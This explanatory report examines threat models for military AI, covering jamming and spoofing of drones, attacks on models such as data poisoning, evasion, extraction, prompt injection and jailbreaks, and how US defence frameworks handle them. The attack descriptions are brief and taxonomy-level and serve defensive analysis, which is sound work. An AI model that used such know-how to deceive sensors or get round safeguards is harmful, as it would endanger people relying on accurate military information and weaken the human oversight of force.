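# Threat models for military AI: jamming, deception and escalation risk

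## What a threat model is, and what makes an environment contested

A threat model is a structured account of what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, how the attack could reach it and what harm would follow. Software engineers use threat models to decide which weaknesses in a network to fix. Military analysts face the same task with artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces now use to steer drones, sift surveillance images and suggest targets. Their task is harder because a wartime opponent will routinely interfere with radio links and sensors, and because a mistake by one machine can draw governments into a wider conflict.

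### The parts of a threat model

A threat model begins with the asset, the thing worth protecting. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) *Risk Lexicon* (2010) counts information and processes as assets, along with people and structures. For example, a reconnaissance drone might watch a road near a disputed border and report military vehicles to a command post. The aircraft may be cheap, but the command post's information about the road is valuable, and an opponent can spoil it without touching the aircraft.

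DHS defines an adversary as a person, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to. Some adversaries lack the means to act on their intentions, and DHS reserves the word "threat" for those with both intent and means. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) expresses this as threat = intent × capability, so there is no threat if either factor is zero.

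An analyst then has to state the adversary's goal more precisely than "defeat the drone." The adversary might want to blind the camera for an hour while a convoy passes, or to make the drone report a convoy that does not exist. A spare aircraft may restore a lost view, but it won't help against a false report if it carries the same model and makes the same mistake.

An attacker's knowledge and access determine which of these goals are realistic. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes a "white-box" attacker as one who knows the system fully and a "black-box" attacker as one who has only limited access to it. An army that captures an intact drone may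 get much closer to white-box knowledge. Access is separate from knowledge. A soldier who knows nothing about the drone's software can still change what its camera records, and a contractor who supplies training images can affect the model months before the drone flies.

The route of attack, which DHS calls the attack path, is the series of steps an adversary takes to plan, prepare and carry out the attack. Attacks on AI often use the system's ordinary inputs. Many exploit its dependence on data, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, so restricting access to the computer does not stop them.

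The last element is the consequence. DHS lists human, economic, mission and psychological consequences, and it separates direct effects from indirect ones, which come from knock-on effects and later decisions. An attack on the border drone may directly cause only one wrong report. The indirect effect depends on what the command post does with that report and how the government across the border responds. DHS warns that indirect consequences may be larger and last longer than direct ones. In military AI, they are often the main reason for doing the analysis.

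### Threats, hazards and the risk formula

Fog and smoke can both hide a convoy, and they may look much the same to the drone's camera. In DHS's terms, fog is a hazard, a source of harm that nobody directs at anyone, while smoke that an opponent releases to hide the convoy is part of a threat. They call for different kinds of evidence because an opponent, unlike fog, reacts to countermeasures. DHS describes how adversaries respond to a defence by changing their timing, target, resources or method. If trials show that the drone copes with the weather on nine days in ten, that is decent evidence of how it will handle next month's fog, but little evidence of how it will handle an opponent who studies it and acts on a day when it can't cope.

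Some agencies use "threat" more broadly. A training page from FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, includes natural occurrences, and a glossary from NIST includes any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system. Anyone comparing two lists of threats therefore has to check whether both cover bad weather and broken equipment. The narrower sense suits military AI better because it keeps attention on an opponent who reacts. Hazards still belong in the analysis. A drone that strays over a border because of a software fault is what DHS calls an accidental hazard, but the government on the other side may well take it for an attack.

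The Federation of American Scientists combines the pieces in a formula familiar from national-security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that create a path to harm. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in the technology, or in the institution that runs it, that let a threat cause harm. Consequence is the harm that results. DHS expresses threat as the probability that someone attempts an attack, and vulnerability as the probability that the attempt succeeds. In its example, a site protected by guards and security equipment faces a 5 percent chance of an attempted attack. The guards fail 10 percent of the time and the equipment fails 30 percent of the time. If the two safeguards fail independently, an attempted attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015,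 or 0.15 percent.

The formula is useful because it shows where a defender can act. The Federation's nuclear examples are Cold War hotlines, which made the superpowers less vulnerable to misreading each other, and arms-control treaties such as New START, which tried to limit the consequences of a war by capping arsenals. The Federation considers vulnerability the term defenders can often shape most directly, since weaknesses reflect their own choices about design and use.

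But the Federation itself calls the formula a heuristic and warns against treating the multiplied terms as independent, because adversaries adapt, a new defence moves the weak point, and consequences change what people do next. DHS noted in 2010 that when an event depends on human will, its probability may depend on its consequences. For example, a false alarm in a missile-warning system would be very harmful, which gives some opponents a reason to cause one.

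### Three kinds of military AI

Military use of AI predates the current wave of investment. In the late 1980s the United States was already developing software to plan the movement of people and supplies, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study-group paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. Three newer kinds of system matter most for jamming, deception and escalation.

Onboard perception and guidance software lets an uncrewed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle recognise objects, follow a target or find its way with little or no help from an operator. The Belfer Center describes uncrewed boats for contested waters and aircraft that share data and carry out missions as a group. The war in Ukraine shows how many machines could carry such software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that drones conduct roughly 80 percent of strike missions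 on both sides. In October 2025 alone, Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. These figures do not show how many of the drones could choose or follow a target unaided.

Sensor and warning systems turn radar returns, images or intercepted signals into detections and alerts. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, used image-recognition networks to find and classify possible targets in large volumes of surveillance data. The output of a national early-warning system can change how a government reads an opponent's behaviour and lead it to raise the readiness of its forces, so an error may have serious effects before anyone fires a weapon.

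A decision-support system analyses information and recommends targets or courses of action to the people who formally make the decision. The Belfer Center's examples include Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which process satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to support targeting. Some newer systems use language models, which learn from large bodies of text and can summarise reports or draft plans. The Federation of American Scientists worries that assessments from such models carry an "aura of objectivity" that hides weak assumptions.

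The three kinds of system often form a chain. A drone's camera supplies a detection, a warning system combines it with other signals, and a decision-support system turns the result into a recommendation. If the first detection is wrong, the error can reach a commander in a briefing that doesn't show the detection came from a blurred image.

### How a trained model reaches an answer

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using millions of adjustable values called weights, and produces a score for each possible category. A common final step, the softmax function, raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs add up to one and look like probabilities. If the categories are truck, tank and bus, and the scores are 4, 1 and 0,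 "truck" receives about 94 percent. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with correct labels on many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, so nobody has to write a rule for what a truck looks like. A language model similarly scores the possible next fragments of a sentence, selects one and repeats, and its recommendation is the resulting text.

Training constrains the weights only through the examples it uses. If this classifier is given an image of a combine harvester, it will still divide 100 percent among truck, tank and bus, because those are its only options. It may again give "truck" 94 percent. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but nobody can tell from the percentage alone that an input is unfamiliar.

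Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), contrasts this with older automated weapons, which also caused tragic accidents, but investigators could reconstruct the logic of those failures afterwards. A machine-learning system's behaviour outside its training conditions is not reliably predictable. The advocacy group accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy, so its point is about where such systems can safely operate.

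War makes the problem worse because it produces unfamiliar inputs and few records to learn from. The Federation of American Scientists finds few, if any, cases of AI-supported decisions in nuclear or near-nuclear crises that could be used to check a model. Standard benchmarks rarely include deception. Simulations and red teams, groups that attack their own side's system to find its weaknesses, can fill part of the gap. But simulations may miss how an opponent adapts, and red teams can only try what their members think of. A high test score is therefore good evidence of how a system will perform in conditions like those in the test, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on a battlefield that an opponent has deliberately altered.

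### Contested environments

A contested environment is one in which an opponent actively interferes with sensors, communications, navigation or computing. The standard military term for the resulting state of communications is DDIL (denied, degraded, intermittent and limited). A link may be absent, poor in quality, on and off, or too narrow for the data a unit needs to send. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, written for the Atlantic Council think tank, Daniels (2026) argues that US forces should expect poor or absent connectivity in most future operations, and names jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons as possible causes.

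Electronic warfare is the military use of the radio spectrum to block, deceive or locate an opponent's systems. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, such as a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal that makes a drone miscalculate its position. Operators usually notice jamming, but the display may look normal after a successful spoof.

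Daniels sees AI as a partial remedy for these conditions. An autonomous system could keep tracking a target after losing contact with its operator, and decision-support software could help a headquarters make sense of incomplete information. The benefit is real, but once the link is lost, the force depends on the onboard model to do work that an operator would otherwise have done or checked.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A government can therefore escalate without meaning to, if its opponent sees the change as significant. Work by the Atlantic Council with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist holds that escalation thresholds will continue to depend on effects on the ground, not on whether a weapon uses AI. It adds that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for human error, misperception and miscalculation.

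### Why the risks depend on one another

A capable opponent can cause lost communications, deceived sensors and escalation together. An organisation that has its radio engineers, machine-learning team and policy staff each assess one of these problems, then adds up the results, will therefore get a less reliable assessment than if the problems struck at random, when this method would work tolerably well.

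According to the Federation of American Scientists, electronic warfare and the loss of satellite navigation force a military to rely more on autonomy in the field. As conditions worsen, operators may defer more to automated functions, which fail in ways that people understand poorly. The opponent then adapts to exploit those failures. The Federation considers such dynamics already observable in Ukraine, though it does not estimate how often the whole sequence occurs.

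Applying DHS's numbers to a drone shows how much the dependence can matter. In this version of the example, the guards become an operator who misses 10 percent of the drone's false reports, and the security equipment becomes a classifier that an opponent's decoy fools 30 percent of the time. If the two fail independently, a decoy gets past both with probability 0.03. If the opponent also jams the link, and the drone can act without its operator, the operator can't see or catch false reports. The probability then rises tenfold to 0.3, even if the classifier performs no worse than before. The threat term may rise too, because an attack that works more often is more tempting.

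The same jamming can also make the consequences worse, because the operator may be unable to recall the drone and the commander may not know what it did. If the drone strikes the wrong vehicle, the opponent may gain a pretext for retaliation while the government that sent the drone is still trying to find out what happened. An opponent that can jam but cannot deceive the classifier does not pose this combined problem, so the analyst has to establish which adversaries can do both before multiplying any probabilities.

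## What current military risk frameworks cover

An officer assessing the border drone can use the US Department of Defense's guide to securing AI software, its directive on autonomy in weapons and its standard for system safety. The department's engineers also draw on public catalogues of attacks. Different offices wrote these documents for different purposes, so a danger that spans more than one office's subject can go unassessed even when everyone follows the rules.

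### The Pentagon's AI cybersecurity guide

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies to any AI system that the department or its contractors operate, from cloud software to autonomous vehicles. Tailoring means selecting from a large government catalogue the security measures, called controls, that suit a particular system. Three objectives guide the choice. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not see it, such as an opponent trying to copy a drone's AI model. Integrity means preventing improper changes to information, such as an opponent altering the images used to train the model. Availability means timely and reliable access to information, which an opponent could disrupt by crashing the server that processes the drone's pictures. The guide treats confidentiality and integrity as the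 usual priorities, but adds that soldiers also need information in time to use it.

The guide then sorts threats by phase of the system's life. During design, the main concern is that an adversary compromises the hardware, data, software or model before the department acquires it. During training, an attacker might add false data, change existing data or labels, or alter the learning process. The guide lists 23 threats to systems in use, including evading the model, copying it, gaining access to its physical surroundings and flooding it with "chaff" data to distort its output. During monitoring, an adversary may send inputs meant to make the checking too expensive.

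An authorising official decides whether a system may operate, using evidence that data scientists, cybersecurity staff and lawyers help assemble. The computers that host a model need formal authorisation, while the model itself needs only a cybersecurity assessment, which goes into the same file. If engineers cannot fix a serious weakness before deployment, the official can refuse authorisation or justify the remaining risk in writing. The official is not responsible for how well the model performs, although its test results should inform the decision. An official could therefore properly approve a well-protected model that mistakes combine harvesters for trucks, leaving the testers to deal with that fault.

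The guide does not discuss jamming, spoofing, electronic warfare or conflict escalation. Its nearest entries are denial of service, chaff data and a control named "Fail In Known State", which makes a system return to a predefined condition when it fails. It also calls for testing in a realistic contested environment, but only in one sentence of a passage on supply chains. A careful team could apply these entries to jamming, for instance by treating a drone's radio link as an availability requirement. But the denial-of-service controls cover measures such as network capacity and monitoring, and extra server capacity does little for a receiver that picks up only noise.

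Most of the guide is advice, and military organisations choose which measures to apply. Systems already in operation do not have to meet it, though their owners should consult it at upgrades and annual reviews. It has since become binding for teams writing proprietary software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 allows these teams to use only AI tools that meet the guide's requirements and have formal cybersecurity approval.

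*Pathway to AI Readiness*, a checklist from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has the same emphasis. Its six questions on risk management cover cybersecurity, incident response and who the authorising official is. None covers what a system does when it loses its link, or how an opponent might interpret its behaviour.

### Catalogues of attacks

The guide relies heavily on ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, which the American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains. ATLAS divides attacks into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the adversary's goal at a given stage, such as gaining initial access to a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as compromising a supplier. The Department of Defense describes ATLAS as a living knowledge base built on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by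 red teams and security groups. An entry is therefore good evidence that an attack can work, but weaker evidence of what a wartime opponent will do, since an army that has found a successful deception has good reason to keep it secret.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. The goal may be to make a model less available, make it give wrong answers or extract private information. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds the goal of getting a model to assist with forbidden uses. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. Some attackers control part of the training data, some can alter the model, and others can only submit inputs and observe the results.

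These distinctions help an analyst choose a defence. Suppose an opponent wants to learn which camouflage the drone's classifier will miss. Limiting the number of queries will slow the search if the opponent can reach the classifier only through a network. The limit is useless if the opponent has captured a drone, because the opponent's engineers can test that copy as often as they like.

The final 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy updated its treatment of generative AI and added an index of attacks and mitigations. It is voluntary guidance for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI, with contributions from industry and academia. It covers the model and its data, but not the radio link between a drone and its operator or what a rival government might do after an incorrect model output.

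### What Congress ordered

Congress used similar cybersecurity language in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy. Section 1512 required the Secretary of Defense to put a department-wide AI security policy in place by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the law's enactment on 18 December 2025. The section is reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025).

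The policy must address seven named threats. Three target the model itself: serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model; tampering; and extraction, which means copying the model. Two use a language model's input: prompt injection, in which planted text acts as an instruction, and jailbreaks, which get around a model's restrictions. The other two are data leakage and supply-chain attacks. Congress introduced the list with "including", so the department can add other threats, but Congress did not name jamming or deceived sensors.

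Section 1512 also requires a review of the department's existing practices and a report to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in security, assess the risk from authorised and unauthorised AI software, and identify what further powers or money the department needs. The section does not require publication of the report, so the public may have no direct way to check the review's findings.

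Another provision, section 1532, restricts AI suppliers by nationality. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it bars the department from using AI from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer, or from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The ban closes one route into the supply chain, but it would not stop an American contractor from unknowingly training a model on public images that an opponent had altered.

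Section 1533 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to oversee the assessment of AI models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives 2028 as the deadline for assessing major systems and 2030 as the year the team ends. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, a less authoritative source, gives deadlines of June 2026 for establishing the team and June 2027 for its assessment framework. According to Lawfare, the framework will include testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The testing procedures could cover a jammed drone or a misleading warning, but that depends largely on how the team defines a test.

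A House Armed Services Committee draft bill for fiscal 2027 would add a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The reports could supply some of the wartime records that developers now lack. The draft also contains a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, so Congress may ask the department to collect evidence of failures while deploying AI faster.

### Weapons that lose their link

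The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, mentions jamming by name. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and prioritise them. Designers of both must ensure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force.

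The directive's definition of failure covers both accidents and attacks, with causes that include human error, coding mistakes, degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if the expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. For example, a weapon approved for use against an opponent with a few simple jammers might need another review before it is used against an opponent that can imitate satellite-navigation signals. The directive is much closer to a wartime threat model than anything in the cybersecurity guide.

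Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain defensive systems that fire at incoming equipment under an operator's supervision, such as those protecting a ship from a sudden missile attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Weapons that skip the review must still go through testing.

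The 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The directive has no separate rule for a weapon that loses its link. A jammed weapon that cannot stay within its limits may be unable to obtain input, in which case it has to stop. But if its software still calculates that it is within its limits, the loss of the link does not by itself require it to stop. Spoofing can defeat this safeguard by making the navigation system place the weapon inside its permitted area after it has left.

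The 2012 version of the directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from engaging any target that an authorised operator had not selected before communications were lost. The current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon implies much the same limit, but engineers now have to infer it. The Federation of American Scientists quoted communications degradation among the directive's causes of failure when the first version appeared.

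The directive also covers a narrower range of consequences than an analysis of escalation would. The harm it is meant to limit is an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. But an engagement that goes as intended can still lead to a wider war, for example if a weapon destroys the radar its commander chose and the opposing government takes the loss as the start of a larger attack.

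These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early October.

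In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision compressed testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. A yearly review could be valuable because jammers and decoys change faster than the directive, whose first two versions were more than a decade apart. The benefit depends on testing, because reviewers cannot know whether a weapon copes with a new countermeasure until someone has tested the weapon against it.

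### Software that recommends targets

Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so the border drone and the command-post software that turns its report into a recommendation are both exempt. If the drone mistakes a civilian convoy for a military one, the error could pass through both systems to an officer who orders a strike, and neither system would have been subject to the directive's tests.

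Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that policymakers' limited scrutiny of this software is a serious gap. They attribute it to the assumption that the software preserves human judgement as long as a person authorises the strike. In practice, the software has already selected and ranked the targets that person sees and estimated the civilian harm. Hostile manipulation, outdated data or a fault in the model can therefore influence the use of force even when a human remains formally in control.

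Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement that involved AI-generated targets, and operators would have to review every such target carefully at each stage. The software would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review it as a means or method of warfare. The two also want more testing before the section 1533 team finishes its framework, because the military is already using the software.

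*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes allegations that a US strike on a school in Iran relied on outdated data, that an algorithm had identified the target, and that human oversight missed the error. If the allegations are true, having a person involved did not provide the protection that the exemption assumes.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software within the weapon that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks targets already selected. It therefore covers a targeting aid built into a missile launcher but not a similar program in a headquarters. CSIS would remove this difference by treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would cover the headquarters program, but officials would then have to decide whether a weather forecast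 or a fuel-planning tool is also part of the weapon.

Agreement on terms will be hard to reach. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and recommends tighter definitions in the coming update. The definitions determine who must carry out a threat assessment, so a vague definition may leave no one responsible for assessing a system.

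### Looking for unsafe commands

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's standard method for system safety. Engineers list the ways a system could cause an accident, rate each by severity and probability, and reduce the risk through design changes, safety devices, warnings or training. The more serious the remaining risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. Software rarely fails at a steady, measurable rate, so engineers instead consider how much control it has over a dangerous function, and the standard requires more rigorous work where that control is greater.

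The method can include jamming as a cause of an accident, but its severity scale measures deaths, injuries and damage to equipment or the environment. A drone that crosses a border, harms nobody and returns undamaged would score low, even if the neighbouring government mobilised its army in response.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for unsafe control actions rather than broken parts. The analyst first lists the losses the organisation cannot accept, then maps who controls what and which information each controller receives. For every command, the analyst considers what would happen if the controller didn't give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ended it too soon or too late.

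If jamming blocks the command that recalls the border drone as it drifts across the frontier, the drone flies on even though the transmitter, the receiver and the aircraft may all be working. If spoofing makes the operator's map show the drone on the home side, the operator has no reason to send the command. A search for faulty components could miss both cases. STPA can also handle escalation, since the analyst can name "a border incident that leads to retaliation" as a loss.

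STPA does not estimate how likely an attack is, and it has no catalogue of adversaries, so the result depends on what the analysts think to include. An organisation could combine it with ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy, using STPA to find the dangerous commands and the other two to work out how an opponent might cause them.

Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, covers AI across defence, including decision-support software as well as weapons. It makes senior officials responsible for how their parts of the ministry use AI. Cole and Wilkinson still want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces put AI into service. They also describe a worry in Westminster about a "kill switch", since Britain depends on American technology. In a threat model, an ally that withdrew a service could therefore cause the same loss of availability as an enemy that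 attacked it.

### The risk of waiting

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy argues that slow adoption is a risk. An opponent who fields useful AI first may gain an advantage, and a system provides no protection while it is still in review. Part of this reasoning is already in Directive 3000.09, which notes that minimising failure does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone equipment on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials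 will issue temporary approvals while the paperwork continues.

The argument has force, particularly for a base already under drone attack. An assessment that counts only the harm from using a system will always favour leaving it in storage. But the risk of leaving it there is easier to see, because a commander can count the drones that got through last week. The chance that an opponent will deceive a hastily tested system remains unknown until testers look for it or the opponent succeeds. And if an enemy's new jammer does not count as a material change, an old safety review may carry over to conditions that its testers never considered.

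The frameworks differ most in how they treat lost communications, and only STPA gives an analyst an obvious place to put escalation.

| Framework | Manipulation | Lost communications | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense Tailoring Guide | Detailed list of attacks on data and models | Denial of service, but no mention of jamming | Absent |
| ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 | Main subject | Attacks on a model's availability, not its radio link | Outside their subject |
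| Section 1512 | Seven named threats | Not named | Not named |
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Spoofing, decoys and cyber attacks count as causes of failure | Counts as a cause of failure, with no separate lost-link rule | Only through unintended engagements |
| MIL-STD-882E | Possible cause of an accident | Possible cause of an accident | No place on the severity scale |
| STPA | Possible cause of an unsafe command | Possible cause of a missing or late command | Included if the analyst names it as a loss |

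## How jamming and spoofing change what an AI system does

The border drone depends on radio to exchange commands and pictures with its operator over a control link and to work out its position from satellite signals. An opponent can block the link or falsify the position. Either attack leaves the drone's software making decisions it would not otherwise make, often with worse information.

### How near a jammer has to be

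A jammer doesn't have to silence the operator's transmitter. It only has to be strong enough where the drone is. In free space, with no hills or buildings in the way, the radio power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. Engineers therefore compare the jamming and the wanted signal as they arrive at the receiver:

Jamming-to-signal ratio = (Pj Gj / Ps Gs) × (ds / dj)²

Pj is the jammer's transmitting power and Ps is the control transmitter's. Gj and Gs are their antenna gains, which measure how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the drone. Their distances from the drone are dj and ds. The drone's own antenna doesn't appear because the formula assumes that it receives equally well from both directions.

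Suppose the operator has a 1 W transmitter 10 km from the drone, an opponent has a 10 W jammer 2 km from the drone, and the two antennas have equal gains. The jammer has ten times the power, and being five times closer multiplies that advantage by 25, so the jamming arrives 250 times stronger than the signal. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB is a tenfold increase, so a ratio of 250 is 24 dB.

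The link may still survive if it uses spread spectrum, which spreads a message over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs. The receiver uses the same spreading pattern to reassemble the message, while noise that doesn't follow the pattern stays spread out. If this recovers 20 dB, and the signal must end up 10 dB above the jamming, the link can tolerate jamming that arrives 10 dB, or ten times, stronger than the signal. It fails at 24 dB. With these transmitters, the jamming is ten times stronger than the signal when the jammer and the operator are both 10 km from the drone, so the link fails whenever the jammer is nearer than that.

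A drone on a mission usually flies away from its operator and towards the opponent, so the operator's signal gets weaker as the jammer's gets stronger. If the drone flies straight from the operator towards a jammer 12 km away, it loses contact after 6 km. Increasing the operator's transmitting power tenfold extends that distance only to about 9 km, and the stronger signal is easier for the opponent to locate.

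Sending less data helps more. The gain from spread spectrum is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate, so a link that uses 20 megahertz to carry 200,000 bits per second gains 20 dB. At 200 bits per second it gains 50 dB, and the jammer in the original example would have to come within about 320 m of the drone to break the link. That rate is too low for steering a drone by video, but it is enough for commands like "attack target three" or "come home". Onboard AI can therefore help people keep control, because a drone that flies itself needs very little data from its operator. The US Air Force is trying something similar with larger aircraft. In October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet, whose software carried them out.

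Real battlefields are more complicated than the formula. A hill may block the jammer's signal to the drone, or the operator's. A jammer that covers many channels puts only part of its power into the one the drone is using.

### Why a false position can be worse than none

A satellite-navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from satellites at known positions. With four satellites, it can solve for its three coordinates and the error in its clock. The timing has to be very precise, since radio waves travel 300 m in a millionth of a second. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so their signals arrive extremely faint, and a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them. Encryption makes military signals hard to counterfeit, but many cheap drones rely on civilian signals, whose format is published.

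Jamming leaves the receiver without a position, and the drone's software can respond by slowing down, turning back or using other sensors. Successful spoofing gives the software a false position with no obvious sign that it is wrong. Suppose the border drone is patrolling 1 km inside its own territory, and false signals place it 3 km inside. The autopilot flies 2 km towards the border to get back on course, which puts the drone 1 km across the border while the operator's map shows a normal patrol.

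Many drones also carry inertial sensors, which estimate movement from acceleration and rotation. Software blends the inertial and satellite estimates, giving more weight to the one with the smaller stated uncertainty. A standard method weights each estimate by one over the square of its uncertainty. If the inertial estimate is uncertain by 100 m and the satellite estimate by 5 m, the satellite estimate gets 99.75 percent of the weight, even if it comes from a convincing false signal. With no satellite signal, the drone would fall back on its inertial estimate, and the software could respond to the growing uncertainty by acting more cautiously. Designers can make the software reject a satellite position that suddenly disagrees with the other sensors. This check works less well against a small error that grows slowly, because inertial estimates drift too.

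Spoofing can also corrupt the output of AI that plays no part in flying the drone. The drone locates a truck by adding the truck's direction and distance to its own position, so a 2 km error in the drone's position becomes a 2 km error in the truck's. The classifier may be right to give "truck" a score of 94 percent, but that score doesn't reflect errors in the truck's location. The command post could receive a report that correctly identifies the truck but places it on the wrong side of the border.

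A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below it with stored images. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, describes AI-equipped versions of Russia's Molniya attack drone that navigate this way. Satellite spoofing has no effect on them, but they need recognisable ground and reasonably recent images, so snow or heavy bombardment could disrupt their navigation.

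### What disconnection does to the AI

Once the link fails, the drone has only the software it carries. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it normally runs in a data centre. A drone's computer might have 8 gigabytes of memory. Beskrestnov says the Molniyas usually carry YOLOv5, a family of open-source object detectors. Its small version has about 7 million weights, which take up around 14 megabytes. Ukrainian developers also choose small models. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how they use small datasets to train models that run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain when the battlefield changes.

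A small model that only has to find armoured vehicles may find them as well as a larger one would. But it can't compare today's picture with last week's surveillance, or work out that a supposed missile launcher is standing in a farmyard at harvest time. A larger model or an analyst at headquarters might do both. The opponent can also remove the larger model by attacking the building it runs in. TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’* warns that losing a single frontline AI data centre could do serious damage.

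The drone's information also goes out of date. A truck that drives at 40 km/h for half an hour after the last update could be anywhere within 20 km, an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres. An outdated target list may be even more dangerous, because a building's use can change while its location stays the same. If headquarters learns that families are sheltering in a warehouse, a disconnected drone may still have the warehouse listed as an ammunition store.

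When drones operate in a group, some may receive an update that others miss. A drone with a false reading of its own position might report a truck 2 km from where the others detect it, so headquarters counts two trucks. A drone that has lost contact might attack a truck the group has already hit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) points out that human pilots can fall back on intuition, training and communication, while engineers have to program autonomous systems in advance to coordinate, even if different companies built them.

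Russia has tried at least two ways to keep drones coordinated despite jamming. One is mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. Shortening each hop from 10 km to 2 km reduces the jamming-to-signal ratio by a factor of 25 if the jammer stays the same distance from the receiver. The other is visual markings, which Russia's V2U attack drones appear to use to coordinate, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Jammers can't block painted markings, but they carry much less information than radio messages. In January, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, with software said to replan their routes during jamming. Nobody has independently verified that claim.

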